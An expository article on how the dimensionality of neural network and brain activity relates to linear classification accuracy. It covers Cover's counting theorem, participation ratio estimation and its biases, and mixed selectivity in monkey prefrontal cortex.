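# Dimensionality of Neural Network Representations and Classification Accuracy

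## Hidden states, linear readouts and why extra dimensions can help

A neural network, biological or artificial, responds to each input with a pattern of activity. The patterns it produces for a set of inputs are its *representation* of those inputs. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often describe a representation by its dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the patterns vary. They also measure how well a simple classifier can use the patterns to sort inputs into classes, such as cats and dogs. Theory from the 1960s shows that such a classifier can sort patterns in more ways when they spread over more dimensions. This relationship depends on conditions that real networks often don't meet, and extra dimensions can leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged or even reduce it.

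### Patterns as points, readouts as boundaries

The activity of a network with N units at one moment is a list of N numbers, called an activity pattern or hidden state. This list is a point in a space with one axis per unit. For three units, this is ordinary three-dimensional space. Nobody can picture the space for a thousand units, but distances and angles work the same way there.

A *linear readout* multiplies the activity of each unit by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The points at which the sum equals the threshold form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. With several classes, the readout computes one sum per class and picks the largest. Two classes are *linearly separable* if some flat boundary separates every pattern of one class from every pattern of the other.

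The patterns are often easier to describe along axes other than those of the individual units. If two units always rise and fall together, their joint activity lies on a diagonal line, so the two units carry only one dimension of variation. Principal component analysis finds such directions by rotating the axes. The first principal component is the direction in which the patterns vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. *Effective dimensionality* is an approximate count of the directions that carry substantial variance, and it need not be a whole number. It is usually computed as the participation ratio of the variances along the principal components.

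### Cover's count of separable labelings

Take P patterns and give each of them one of two labels. There are 2^P ways to do so, and a flat boundary can produce only some of them. Cover (1965), an electrical engineer at Stanford, is the usual reference for the exact number. For boundaries that pass through the origin, it is

C(P, N) = 2 × [ (P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1) ],

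where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n, and is zero if k is larger than n. The formula requires the patterns to be in "general position", which means that every group of N or fewer patterns is linearly independent. The geometry behind it is older. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a technical report for the US Air Force, traced the proof to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

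Orhan (2014) gives a short version of the proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. It starts with P patterns, adds one more, and counts how many new labelings come from each old labeling that a flat boundary can produce. If a boundary that produces the old labeling can pass exactly through the new point, shifting the boundary slightly puts that point on either side, so the old labeling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing a boundary through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(P, N−1) of the old labelings yield two. Hence C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the sum above.

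When the number of patterns P is no larger than the number of dimensions N, every labeling is separable. At P = 2N, exactly half of them are. The separable fraction drops around that point as P increases, and the drop is steeper for larger N, so Cover took 2N as the natural capacity of a linear readout. For 30 patterns, going from 10 to 20 dimensions raises the share of labelings that a flat boundary can produce from about 3 percent to about 97 percent.

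The smallest interesting case is exclusive or (XOR), which has four input patterns: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. If a readout has an adjustable threshold, its decision boundary need not pass through the origin. Reed and Marks (1999) explain in the neural network textbook *Neural Smithing* that the threshold acts as the weight on an additional input that always equals 1 (a "bias"), so it counts as one more dimension. The two inputs and the bias therefore give N = 3, and a linear readout can produce C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labelings.

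The two missing labelings are XOR and its reverse. Suppose the readout computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and outputs "yes" when the result is positive. For XOR, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be positive. But b and w₁ + w₂ + b must be negative, and they have the same sum, so no choice of weights and bias can produce XOR.

Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third axis leaves three of the four points where they were and lifts (1,1) out of the plane. With N = 4, the number of labelings a flat boundary can produce is now 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16, which is all of them. For XOR itself, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½ is positive for (0,1) and (1,0) and negative for the other two points. Adding the sum x₁ + x₂ instead would not help, because the four points would still lie in one plane. The new axis has to be a nonlinear function of the old ones, and the hidden units of a neural network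 compute such functions. Cover's 1964 report counts labelings in the general case, where the added axes can be squares, products or any other fixed functions of the inputs.

If the patterns of a thousand units all lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, a linear readout can produce no more labelings of them than it could with ten units. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extended Cover's theorem to data of this kind, which usually violate its general-position condition. For data that lie on a collection of s-dimensional flat subspaces, they found that the number of separable labelings depends on s, not on the dimension of the surrounding space. This is a good reason to measure the dimensionality of the patterns rather than just count the units.

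### Why separability is not enough

Cover's theorem concerns fixed points, but real activity is noisy. A readout's resistance to noise depends on its *margin*, the distance from the separating boundary to the nearest pattern. In the XOR example with the product axis, the best boundary has a margin of about 0.20. Suppose a network computes the same product but scales it down by a factor of 100, so that (1,1) rises only 0.01 above the plane. All 16 labelings of the four patterns can still be separated, but the margin for XOR shrinks to 0.0025. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 disturbs every axis, patterns land on the wrong side of the best boundary about 48 percent of the time. At full scale, the same noise causes an error less than once in 10,000 trials. In the scaled-down case, ignoring the third axis and getting three of the four patterns right would be better.

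Cover's count does not reflect this difference, because it depends only on whether the patterns vary along a direction, not on how much. In the doctoral thesis *Revealing structure in trained neural networks through dimensionality-based methods*, Farrell (2020) prefers effective dimensionality for a related reason. A tiny amount of noise in every direction raises the plain count of dimensions to its maximum but barely changes the effective dimensionality. Farrell also argues that only an expansion with a substantial margin raises effective dimensionality, which would make it a rough indicator of robust separability. This is plausible when the added variance pushes the classes apart, but variance can also grow in other directions, which raises effective dimensionality without increasing the margin.

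A readout that can fit any labeling can also fit a random one, so its success on the training patterns is weak evidence that it has learned anything about the classes. Cover's 1964 report quantifies this problem for new patterns. A new pattern is ambiguous if some boundaries that fit all the training labels put it in one class and others put it in the other. If all separable labelings are equally likely, the probability of ambiguity is C(P, N−1) divided by C(P, N). For 30 training patterns in 10 dimensions, this is about 39 percent. Doubling the dimensions to 20 makes nearly every labeling separable, but it also raises the probability of ambiguity to about 96 percent.

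This result assumes randomly assigned labels, and Cover pointed out that it leaves out two things that help in practice: patterns of the same category tend to cluster, and training procedures tend to put the boundary midway between the categories. Reed and Marks make a similar point with two well-separated clusters, which a flat boundary can divide even if they contain far more than 2N patterns. A readout from a high-dimensional representation can therefore still succeed on new inputs, depending on how the patterns of each class are arranged.

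### Variation between classes and within them

Photographs of different dogs, or of one dog from different angles, produce different activity patterns. Each class therefore forms a cloud of points around an average pattern, its center. *Between-class dimensionality* is the effective dimensionality of the centers, and *within-class dimensionality* is that of the spread around them. In experiments where the inputs are noisy copies of fixed patterns, researchers often call these signal and noise dimensionality instead.

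More dimensions among the centers give a readout more ways to group the classes, as in Cover's count, but more variation within the clouds can make the classes harder to separate. A simple measure in *Driven criticality links universal computation and optimal representations* (Roig, Muñoz and Morales, 2026) illustrates this trade-off by subtracting the radii of two clouds from the distance between their centers. If the centers are 5 units apart and each cloud has a radius of 1, the result is 3, which leaves ample room for a boundary. If each radius is 3, the result is −1. A negative value does not prove that the clouds are inseparable, since long, thin clouds can lie side by side. Once a readout is in place, only spread toward its boundary causes errors, not spread parallel to it.

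According to Farrell, keeping the members of a class close together also lets the boundary tilt further without misclassifying any of them, so the readout weights need less precision. Farrell suggests that a network may have to expand its representation to open up a margin before it can usefully pull the members of each class together.

Principal component analysis of all patterns at once does not distinguish variation between classes from variation within them, because the total covariance of the activity is the covariance of the class centers plus the average covariance within the classes. The effective dimensionality can therefore rise because the class centers have spread into new directions or because the patterns within classes have. Only the spread of the centers gives a linear readout more directions for telling the classes apart.

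### Networks whose activity changes over time

In a recurrent network, the units feed back into one another, so each activity pattern depends on the previous one as well as on the current input. The representation changes over time, and its dimensionality depends on the network's dynamics.

Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2025), in *Organizational Regularities in Recurrent Neural Networks*, simulated networks of 50 units with strong random connections, in which three kinds of behavior appear as the balance of excitation and inhibition changes:

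- With mostly excitatory connections, the activity settles into a pattern that no longer changes, which is a *fixed point*.
- With mostly inhibitory connections, all units flip back and forth between high and low activity at every step. This is an *oscillation*.
- With excitation and inhibition in approximate balance, the activity is irregular and does not repeat. This is *chaos*, even though the network's equations contain no randomness.

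Chaotic systems are sensitive to small differences in their starting state, and the *Lyapunov exponent* λ measures this sensitivity. It is the average exponential rate at which two nearby states move apart or together. After t steps, a tiny gap between them has changed by a factor of roughly e^(λt). A gap that halves at every step gives λ = −0.69, and one that doubles gives λ = +0.69. Repeatedly applying the rule "replace x with 4x(1−x)" to a number between 0 and 1 also gives λ = +0.69, so two starting numbers that differ by a millionth are typically nothing alike after about twenty steps. A network of N units has N Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction of displacement. The largest one governs how far apart two states end up (Clark, 2026, *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*).

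The *edge of chaos* is the range of settings at which the largest exponent is close to zero. Clark studies a standard example, a very large network with random connections of adjustable strength g. All activity dies away when g is below 1, and the network is chaotic when g is above 1. Near g = 1, small differences neither shrink nor grow quickly.

A *reservoir* is a recurrent network whose random connections stay fixed, while the designer trains only a linear readout of its activity. Reservoirs are convenient for experiments because any change in performance must come from the representation or from the fit of the readout. Metzner and colleagues trained readouts of their 50-unit networks to turn the activity that followed each of two input signals into a short target sequence for that signal. Accuracy, scored from 0 to 1 based on the size of the error, was close to 1 with weak connections,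 dropped considerably in the chaotic range, and was again close to 1 in the narrow bands where chaos borders on oscillation or on fixed points. This task hardly needs many dimensions, since there are only two signals to tell apart. Roig and colleagues gave a 2,000-unit reservoir the harder task of predicting a chaotic time series. Both the separation between groups of similar inputs and the quality of prediction peaked when the largest exponent was just below zero.

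Clark's calculations give a reason to doubt that more dimensions always help. In the random network without input, the participation ratio keeps rising as stronger connections drive the network deeper into chaos, the regime where the reservoirs of Metzner and colleagues did badly. The comparison only suggests a conflict, because the two networks differ in size and in whether they receive input. A proper test measures effective dimensionality and accuracy in the same system. An experimenter records the activity patterns, computes their effective dimensionality, trains a linear readout on some of the inputs and scores it on the others. Repeating this across networks, layers, moments in time or settings such as connection strength shows whether effective dimensionality rises and falls with test accuracy.

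## How effective dimensionality is computed from principal components

Effective dimensionality belongs to a network and a set of inputs together. A vision network that receives only bars at different angles will usually produce activity with fewer dimensions than the same network receiving photographs. An experimenter therefore begins by choosing the inputs and the point at which to read the activity. This might be a layer of a vision network, a word position in a language model or a moment after the input in a recurrent network. The rest is arithmetic:

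1. Record the activity of N units for each of P inputs, and arrange it in a table with one row per input and one column per unit.
2. Center the table by subtracting from each unit's activity its average over all inputs.
3. For every pair of units, multiply their centered activities, add up the products over the inputs and divide by P − 1. The results form the covariance matrix, with the variance of each unit on the diagonal and the covariances between units elsewhere.
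4. Compute the eigenvalues of this matrix. They are the variances along the principal components, and listing them from largest to smallest gives the *eigenspectrum*.
5. Summarize the eigenspectrum in a single number.

For two units that each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. This means 90% of the variance lies along the diagonal on which both units' activations increase together.

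Effective dimensionality depends on how the activations are centered. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two methods. Subtracting each unit's average over the inputs leaves the variation that the inputs cause. Subtracting each input's average over the units suits questions about how neurons vary together, and generally gives a different answer. The first method suits classification because a readout that sorts inputs depends on the differences between them. Without centering, the average activation pattern counts as a direction of variation, and if it is much larger than the differences between inputs, the effective dimensionality comes out close to 1.

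### Four ways to summarize the eigenspectrum

Let V₁, V₂, …, V_N be the eigenvalues. The *participation ratio* is

PR = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N)² / (V₁² + V₂² + … + V_N²).

If K eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is K. For the eigenvalues 4, 3, 2 and 1, it is 10²/30, or about 3.33, so the activity is about as spread out as if it varied equally in just over three directions. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) uses the measure in this sense to follow a language model's activity from layer to layer.

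The *effective rank* starts from each component's share of the total variance, pᵢ = Vᵢ/(V₁ + … + V_N), and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

ER = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The effective rank also equals K for K equal eigenvalues. For eigenvalues of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28 and the effective rank is about 3.6. This is higher than the participation ratio, which squares the eigenvalues and so gives the small ones less influence. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which uses both to measure the variety of language models' answers, notes that they usually agree on direction but can differ considerably in size when there are many small eigenvalues.

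A third summary is the number of components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance. In the example, three components reach 90 percent and all four are needed for 95 percent. This count is easy to explain, but the choice of share is arbitrary. Some authors also call it "effective rank". *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) uses the term this way for small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained to predict sequences of symbols. With full information about the sequence, the last layer's activity needed 16 components on average to reach 95 percent of its variance, twice the 8 needed for the probabilities that an ideal predictor would have to track.

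Summarizing the eigenvalues in a single number discards information. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) compares the eigenvalues 7, 7, 1 with 9, 3, 3. Both sets have a participation ratio of 2.27, but the first describes a flat disk and the second an elongated cigar. The effective rank is about 2.4 for the disk and 2.6 for the cigar. Two components capture 93 percent of the variance in the disk and 80 percent in the cigar.

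The *decay exponent* α describes the shape of the whole eigenspectrum when it follows a power law, with the variance of component n proportional to n^(−α). A larger α means that variance is concentrated in fewer components. For 1,000 components, the measures come out as follows:

| Decay exponent α | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Components for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 510 | 790 | 810 |
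| 1 | 34 | 180 | 470 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 6 |

All four measures rank these three spectra in the same order, but they give very different values for the middle one. Chun and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that if the participation ratio is D, the first D components usually explain 70 to 80 percent of the variance. At α = 1, the participation ratio is 34, but the first 34 components explain only 55 percent. The participation ratio also depends on how many components the power law covers. Extending the power law to 10,000 components raises the participation ratio from 34 to 58 at α = 1, but leaves it at 2.5 at α = 2.

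To estimate α, researchers plot variance against rank on logarithmic axes, where a power law appears as a straight line with slope −α, and fit that slope. The estimate depends on which ranks they include, so a fitted exponent means little without that range. The first few components often depart from the line. Among the last components, noise flattens the curve by adding variance to every component, while having too few inputs bends it down because P centered patterns span at most P − 1 dimensions. In whole-brain recordings of larval zebrafish, Wang and colleagues found only an approximate power law, over about a tenfold range.

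Some papers report an exponent for the histogram of the eigenvalues instead of their ranking. Wang and colleagues give both forms for their model of brain activity. If variance falls with rank n as n^(−α), the histogram falls with variance V as V^(−(1 + 1/α)). A larger α therefore gives a smaller histogram exponent, which is 3 when α is 0.5 and 1.5 when α is 2.

### Pooling, averaging and standardizing

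An experimenter can also treat the activity at every moment as a separate pattern instead of choosing one moment. If the activity varies equally along ten directions early in a trial and along ten others later, the participation ratio is 10 at each moment and 20 for the pooled data. The pooled value would overstate the number of dimensions available to a readout that works at a single moment.

Pooling can also lower the count. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, recorded 125 to 520 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice facing a blank gray screen. The activity switched between 5 and 11 states per session, each with its own pattern of firing rates. To compare the states, they wrote the participation ratio in terms of the entries of the covariance matrix:

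PR = N / [1 + h² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)].

Here h is the standard deviation of the units' variances, m is the average covariance between units, and s is the standard deviation of those covariances, all divided by the average variance. Both m and s were larger over a whole session than within a state, especially m, because a switch of state changes the activity of many neurons at once. In a large population, these larger values make the pooled participation ratio smaller. The participation ratio also differed between states of the same session, typically by about half its average value or more.

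Without averaging, effective dimensionality reflects both the differences between inputs and the random variation between repeats of the same input. Averaging the activity over several presentations of each input reduces the random variation and preserves the differences between inputs, so the result is closer to signal dimensionality.

Standardizing means dividing each unit's centered activity by its standard deviation, which turns the covariance matrix into a correlation matrix. For ten independent units, one with a variance of 100 and nine with a variance of 1, the participation ratio is 1.2 before standardizing and 10 after. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) standardizes with good reason, because it compares survey answers from people with answers simulated by language models, and the total variance differs between these sources. The choice is less clear for neural activity,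 since standardizing gives a nearly silent, noisy unit as much weight as a strongly responsive one. If the readout uses the raw activity, dimensionality should be computed from the raw activity too.

### Too few inputs and too few units

The participation ratio of a limited sample is usually too low. Suppose that a network has 100 independent units of equal variance, so that the true value is 100. With only 100 inputs, any two units will appear to vary together slightly by chance, with a typical covariance of 1/√100, or 0.1. Putting s = 0.1 and N = 100 into the formula of Dahmen and colleagues gives a participation ratio of about 50. In general, for equal variance in N directions and P samples, the naive estimate is about

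NP / (N + P).

The estimate rises to 91 with 1,000 inputs and falls to 17 with 20 inputs. The bias also makes differences between networks look smaller. With 100 inputs and all units recorded, a network with 50 equal dimensions appears to have about 33 and one with 500 appears to have about 83, so a tenfold difference looks like a factor of 2.5.

Recordings from brains have the further problem that they include only some of the neurons. Chun and colleagues show that the two shortages add up. If D is the participation ratio for unlimited inputs and units, the naive estimate is approximately given by

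1/PR ≈ 1/P + 1/N + 1/D,

provided that P, N and D are large and the patterns have similar overall strength, as do the units. For P = N = D = 100, the estimate is only 33.

Chun and colleagues correct this error by leaving out the terms that cause it. If we ignore centering, the denominator of the participation ratio is an average of products of four activities, those of two units a and b for two inputs i and j. When i and j are different inputs with unrelated patterns, the products vary in sign and cancel. When i and j are the same input, or a and b are the same unit, the product consists of squares and cannot be negative, so it never cancels. These products inflate the denominator, especially in small samples, where they make up a larger share of the terms. The correction drops terms with a repeated input or unit from both the numerator and the denominator. Centering brings in products that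 involve up to four inputs, so the method needs at least four. Taking a ratio introduces a small remaining bias, which is noticeable only in very small samples.

The first test of the estimator used artificial data with 50 true dimensions and added noise. For 200 inputs and 100 units, the formula above gives a naive estimate of about 29, even without the noise. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. The second test used random subsets of four recordings of responses to natural images, from the visual cortex of mice, two visual areas of macaques and the visual cortex of humans. The corrected estimate varied least with the number of inputs and units. The true dimensionality of these recordings is unknown, so the only available check is stability, which is weaker evidence than the result on artificial data.

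Researchers can record every unit in a language model, so only the inputs are limited. Chun and colleagues recorded 4,096 units per layer in Llama 3 while it processed 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the naive estimate was much too low in every layer, but it still followed the overall pattern of rising toward the middle layers and then falling. The corrected estimate also revealed finer differences between layers. Naive values can therefore be good enough to rank the layers of one network on the same inputs, but not to compare studies with different sample sizes.

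Counts based on a share of the variance have similar problems. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) counted the components needed to explain 95 percent of the variance in a language model's gradients (the sensitivities that training uses) rather than its activity. For three large models with only 200 samples each, the counts were 96 to 107. The leading directions changed when the samples were split in half, so the paper treats the counts as describing the sample rather than the model.

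To account for missing neurons, Dahmen and colleagues measured h, m and s in the neurons they had, assumed that these values would stay the same in a larger population, and increased N in the formula to 10,000. When s is 0.1 and h and m are zero, for example, the participation ratio is 50 for 100 neurons, 91 for 1,000 and 99 for 10,000. Weak covariances, which hardly matter in a small sample, keep it from ever exceeding 100.

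They checked the method on calcium imaging of mouse frontal cortex, where they could record 10,000 neurons. Extrapolations from 275 of these neurons were on average within one standard deviation (typically 28 percent) of the measured value. This supports using the method to distinguish low from high dimensionality, but not to detect small differences. The method also corrects only for missing neurons, so if s includes chance covariances from a short recording, the extrapolated value will include that error.

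Sample size also complicates comparing dimensionality within classes to dimensionality between them. The covariance matrices for the two kinds of variation add up to the total, but their participation ratios do not. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, the classes are 15 language models and the patterns are numerical codes for their answers. With one wording of the prompts, the participation ratio averaged 19 within a model, about 6 between the models' average answers and 45 for all answers together. The total may exceed the sum of the other two because answers vary in different directions for different models. But each model gave only 50 answers per topic, compared with 750 in the pool, and correcting for this alone would raise the within-model average from 19 to roughly 31. The value between models also cannot exceed 14, because 15 average answers span at most 14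 dimensions around their mean.

### Noise raises the count

Unlike a small sample, which lowers the participation ratio, noise raises it. Suppose the signal varies in 10 of 100 directions, with a variance of 1 in each, and noise adds a variance of 0.1 in all 100. Although the noise is weak in each direction, it raises the participation ratio from 10 to 31. Averaging over ten repeats reduces the noise variance to 0.01 and the participation ratio to about 12.

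Splitting the data removes the inflation with fewer repeats. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) used this method on eight small language models of the same design. Oskin averaged the activity for each word or word fragment over many contexts, but the number of contexts was limited, so some noise remained. Oskin therefore divided the contexts into two halves, averaged each half separately and computed the covariance between the two sets of averages. The signal is the same in both halves, so it remains in the covariance, while independent noise cancels on average. Cross-validated principal component analysis applies the same idea to the variance of each component.

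In Oskin's models, the correction changed the participation ratio by less than one unit, compared with values of around 100 in the early layers of successfully trained models. The noise therefore had little effect on the participation ratio. This was not obvious beforehand, because the noise variance differed by a factor of 700 between the models.

Chun and colleagues build a similar correction into their estimator. It needs two repeats of each input, and each product combines activities from both, which removes noise that is independent between the repeats. A slow drift in the recording or a lasting change in the animal's alertness affects both repeats alike, so the correction leaves part of that error. It is important to use both corrections because noise and small samples bias the naive estimate in opposite directions, which can make it look plausible by accident.

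### Curved surfaces

Principal components are straight lines, so all these measures count the dimensions of a flat space. The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point within the data. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) gives the example of cities on a globe. Each city has three coordinates in space, but latitude and longitude are enough to identify it, so the intrinsic dimension is two. However, the participation ratio is three for points spread evenly over the globe.

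The two numbers can be much further apart. For example, 100 neurons might each respond to a narrow range of the directions an animal can face. The direction is a single angle, so the activity patterns lie on a closed curve with an intrinsic dimension of one. But different angles activate different neurons, so the curve bends through many dimensions of the activity space. *Unsupervised learning universal critical behavior via the intrinsic dimension* (2020) reports a simple case from physics. In a model of a magnet at zero temperature, all the microscopic arrows line up, so a single angle describes them, but principal component analysis found two dimensions.

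TwoNN ("two nearest neighbors") is a common way to estimate intrinsic dimension, and Hadfield (2026) describes the steps in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*. For each point, one measures the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors and divides the second by the first. If the data have intrinsic dimension d, the fraction of points whose ratio exceeds x is x^(−d). Half of the ratios exceed 2 on a line, but in ten dimensions half exceed only 1.07, because the two neighbors are usually at almost the same distance. To estimate d, one plots the logarithm of the fraction against the logarithm of x and fits a line, which has slope −d.

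Hadfield found that TwoNN underestimates the dimension of artificial data whose true dimension is known. Chun and colleagues found a large overestimate when they added noise, which spreads points off the surface in every direction. They got better estimates by applying their corrected participation ratio to small neighborhoods, where a curved surface is almost flat.

For recurrent networks with known equations, Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, compute dimension from the Lyapunov exponents. They do not use neighbor distances because the data needed grows exponentially with the dimension. They add the exponents from the largest down until the next one would make the sum negative, then interpolate to count a fraction of that exponent. With exponents of 0.3, 0 and −0.5, the first two sum to 0.3, which offsets 0.3/0.5 of the third, so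 the dimension is 2.6. This *attractor dimension* describes the set of states to which the activity settles.

Linear and intrinsic measures sometimes agree on a trend. Chun and colleagues note that the rise and fall in linear dimensionality across the layers of Llama 3 resembles one reported in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), which used TwoNN, an intrinsic measure. For a linear readout, though, linear dimensionality is the relevant measure, because a flat boundary can divide a closed curve in many ways if the curve bends through many dimensions, even though its intrinsic dimension is one.

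### Conditions for a fair comparison with accuracy

The same biases can create a false relationship between dimensionality and accuracy. More training inputs usually improve a readout, and they also raise the naive participation ratio. Comparing a network tested on 1,000 inputs with one tested on 100 could therefore make higher dimensionality look helpful, even if both networks have the same true dimensionality. Recording more units has the same two effects. Noise raises the participation ratio but makes the readout less accurate, so it can make higher dimensionality look harmful. A fair test uses the same inputs, the same number of inputs per class and the same number of units for every network, and it matches the noise or removes it from the estimate of dimensionality. Correcting the participation ratio is not enough, because the readout still benefits from additional data.

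Most experimenters train the readout with *regularization*, a penalty on large weights that keeps it from fitting noise in the training data. Ridge regression, a standard method, multiplies each component's influence by V/(V + k), where V is the component's variance and k is the strength of the penalty. With k = 1, a component with a variance of 4 keeps 80 percent of its influence, and one with a variance of 0.01 keeps about 1 percent. A strong penalty therefore removes most of the influence of small components, which in some reservoirs carry the information about the classes.

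Multiplying all the activity by ten multiplies every variance by 100. This leaves the participation ratio unchanged, but the smaller component now keeps 50 percent of its influence. Using the same k for every network would therefore favor networks with stronger activity. It is fairer to choose k separately for each network by the same procedure. The procedure tries the same range of values relative to the network's total variance and keeps the one that works best on inputs used neither for training nor for the final score.

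## Monkey prefrontal cortex: dimensionality on correct and error trials

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) compared monkeys' correct and error trials on the same task, which kept the neurons and inputs constant. They used recordings from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports short-term memory and the use of rules. When the monkeys were about to make a mistake, a linear readout of their activity patterns could implement fewer classifications than on correct trials.

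### The memory task

On each trial, a monkey saw two objects one after the other, each followed by a delay, and had to remember both objects and their order. The first object came from a set of four and the second from the remaining three. Two types of memory test alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. In the recognition test, the monkey saw another sequence and released a bar if it matched the original sequence. In the recall test, three objects appeared together and the monkey had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order. The four first objects, three second objects and two tests gave 24 conditions.

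The data came from 237 neurons in two monkeys. Because some neurons were recorded in different sessions, Rigotti and colleagues combined trials of the same condition into artificial population patterns. This discards any tendency of neurons to fluctuate together from trial to trial, though losing this information seemed to have little effect on decoding accuracy.

Many neurons responded to combinations of conditions. One fired most when object C came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another fired most when object A or D came second, but only in recall blocks and only after object C.

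### Why responses to combinations add dimensions

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, explain the advantage of such neurons with two variables, the loudness of a sound and the contrast of an image. The following firing rates, in spikes per second, are made up to illustrate the argument:

| Neuron | Quiet, low contrast | Loud, low contrast | Quiet, high contrast | Loud, high contrast |
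|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sound only | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 2: image only | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 3: sum of both | 5 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| 4: combination | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Neurons 1 and 2 have *pure selectivity*, and neuron 3 has *linear mixed selectivity*. For all three, the last rate equals the second plus the third minus the first. The first three activity patterns therefore determine the fourth, and all four lie in one plane, however many such neurons the population contains. A linear readout of these patterns cannot solve the XOR problem, which here means responding to "loud, high contrast" and "quiet, low contrast" but not to the other two conditions.

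Neuron 4 breaks the rule, because its response to the combination is 20, not 5 + 5 − 5 = 5. This is called *nonlinear mixed selectivity*, where the response to a combination differs from the sum of the responses to its parts. Like the product axis in the earlier XOR example, neuron 4 moves the fourth pattern out of the plane and makes every labeling separable. Copies of neuron 4 would add no further dimensions, so a larger task needs neurons that respond most to different combinations.

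For two variables with k values each, Fusi and colleagues put the limit at 2k − 1 dimensions for pure selectivity, counting the threshold as one, and k² for nonlinear mixed selectivity, so the gap widens as k grows. The same reasoning gives 8 dimensions for purely selective neurons in the monkeys' task, compared with a maximum of 24 for its 24 conditions. Three of the 8 come from the first object, three from the second, one from the type of test and one from the threshold.

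### Counting the labelings

Rigotti and colleagues estimated dimensionality from the performance of a linear readout instead of from the participation ratio. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to assign one of two labels to each of 24 conditions. For a given labeling, they trained the readout to output each condition's label on every trial of that condition, then tested it on held-out trials. They estimated how many labelings passed this test and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as dimensionality d.

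Testing on new trials keeps noise from inflating the result, because a boundary fitted to noise in the training trials fails on new ones. Fusi and colleagues add that strong noise parallel to the boundary does not lower the count, whereas a method that only compares signal and noise variance would miss the signal.

To see how d grew with the number of neurons, they created extra neurons by shuffling the object labels of recorded ones. During the delay after the second object, d rose to the maximum of 24. For simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise, d stayed below 8.

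Values of d below the maximum can show which of two sets of patterns supports more labelings, but they do not measure the number of directions in which the patterns vary. For example, by Cover's formula, eight noise-free patterns in four dimensions allow 128 labelings, which gives a d of 7 rather than 4.

### The fall on error trials

The monkeys made too few mistakes in the recognition test to compare correct and error trials, so the comparison uses only the 12 recall conditions and the 121 neurons with enough error trials. For these neurons, the numbers of correct and error trials differed by less than 4 percent. On correct trials, the dimensionality d was close to its maximum of 12, so a readout could implement nearly all of the 4,096 binary labelings of the conditions. On error trials, d was significantly lower, and each decrease of one in d halves the number of labelings a readout can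 implement.

The recordings do not support the simplest explanation, that the monkeys forgot the objects. Readouts trained to identify the first and second object on correct trials did equally well on new correct trials and on error trials. Rigotti and colleagues also ruled out changes in average firing rate, in the variability of single neurons and in how densely the population responded.

A control analysis split each neuron's response into a sum of responses to the separate task variables and a remainder, the nonlinear mixed part. The difference in d between correct and error trials remained significant after removing the sum but became negligible after removing the nonlinear part. The loss of dimensions on error trials therefore came from weaker or less consistent responses to combinations of task variables.

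### Does the fall cause the errors?

Fusi and colleagues argue that losing these dimensions prevents downstream neurons from producing the correct response. However, the evidence is correlational, and Rigotti and colleagues themselves suggest how a third factor could be involved. Neurons with strong nonlinear mixed selectivity are especially sensitive to influences unrelated to the task, so a lapse of attention could disrupt these neurons and separately disrupt the eye movements.

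On error trials, a linear readout can still identify both remembered objects, so it is not obvious which missing classification causes the mistake. The monkey may fail when it has to combine the objects with their positions on the test screen. The measurement cannot show whether this happens, because it came from the delay before that screen appeared.

Similar results in mice make it less likely that the finding is peculiar to this task, but they are also correlational. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons for flexible navigation decisions* (2023), mice had to combine two visual cues, as in XOR, to know which way to turn. In the retrosplenial cortex, a region near the back of the brain, the information per cell about the correct combination was 86 percent lower on error trials. In a more direct test, cited by Fusi and colleagues, a moderate dose of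 amphetamine improved the separation of high-dimensional components of prefrontal activity, while higher doses worsened it. But amphetamine affects much else in the brain, so even a matching change in performance would not show that dimensionality was the cause.

### Discrimination and generalization

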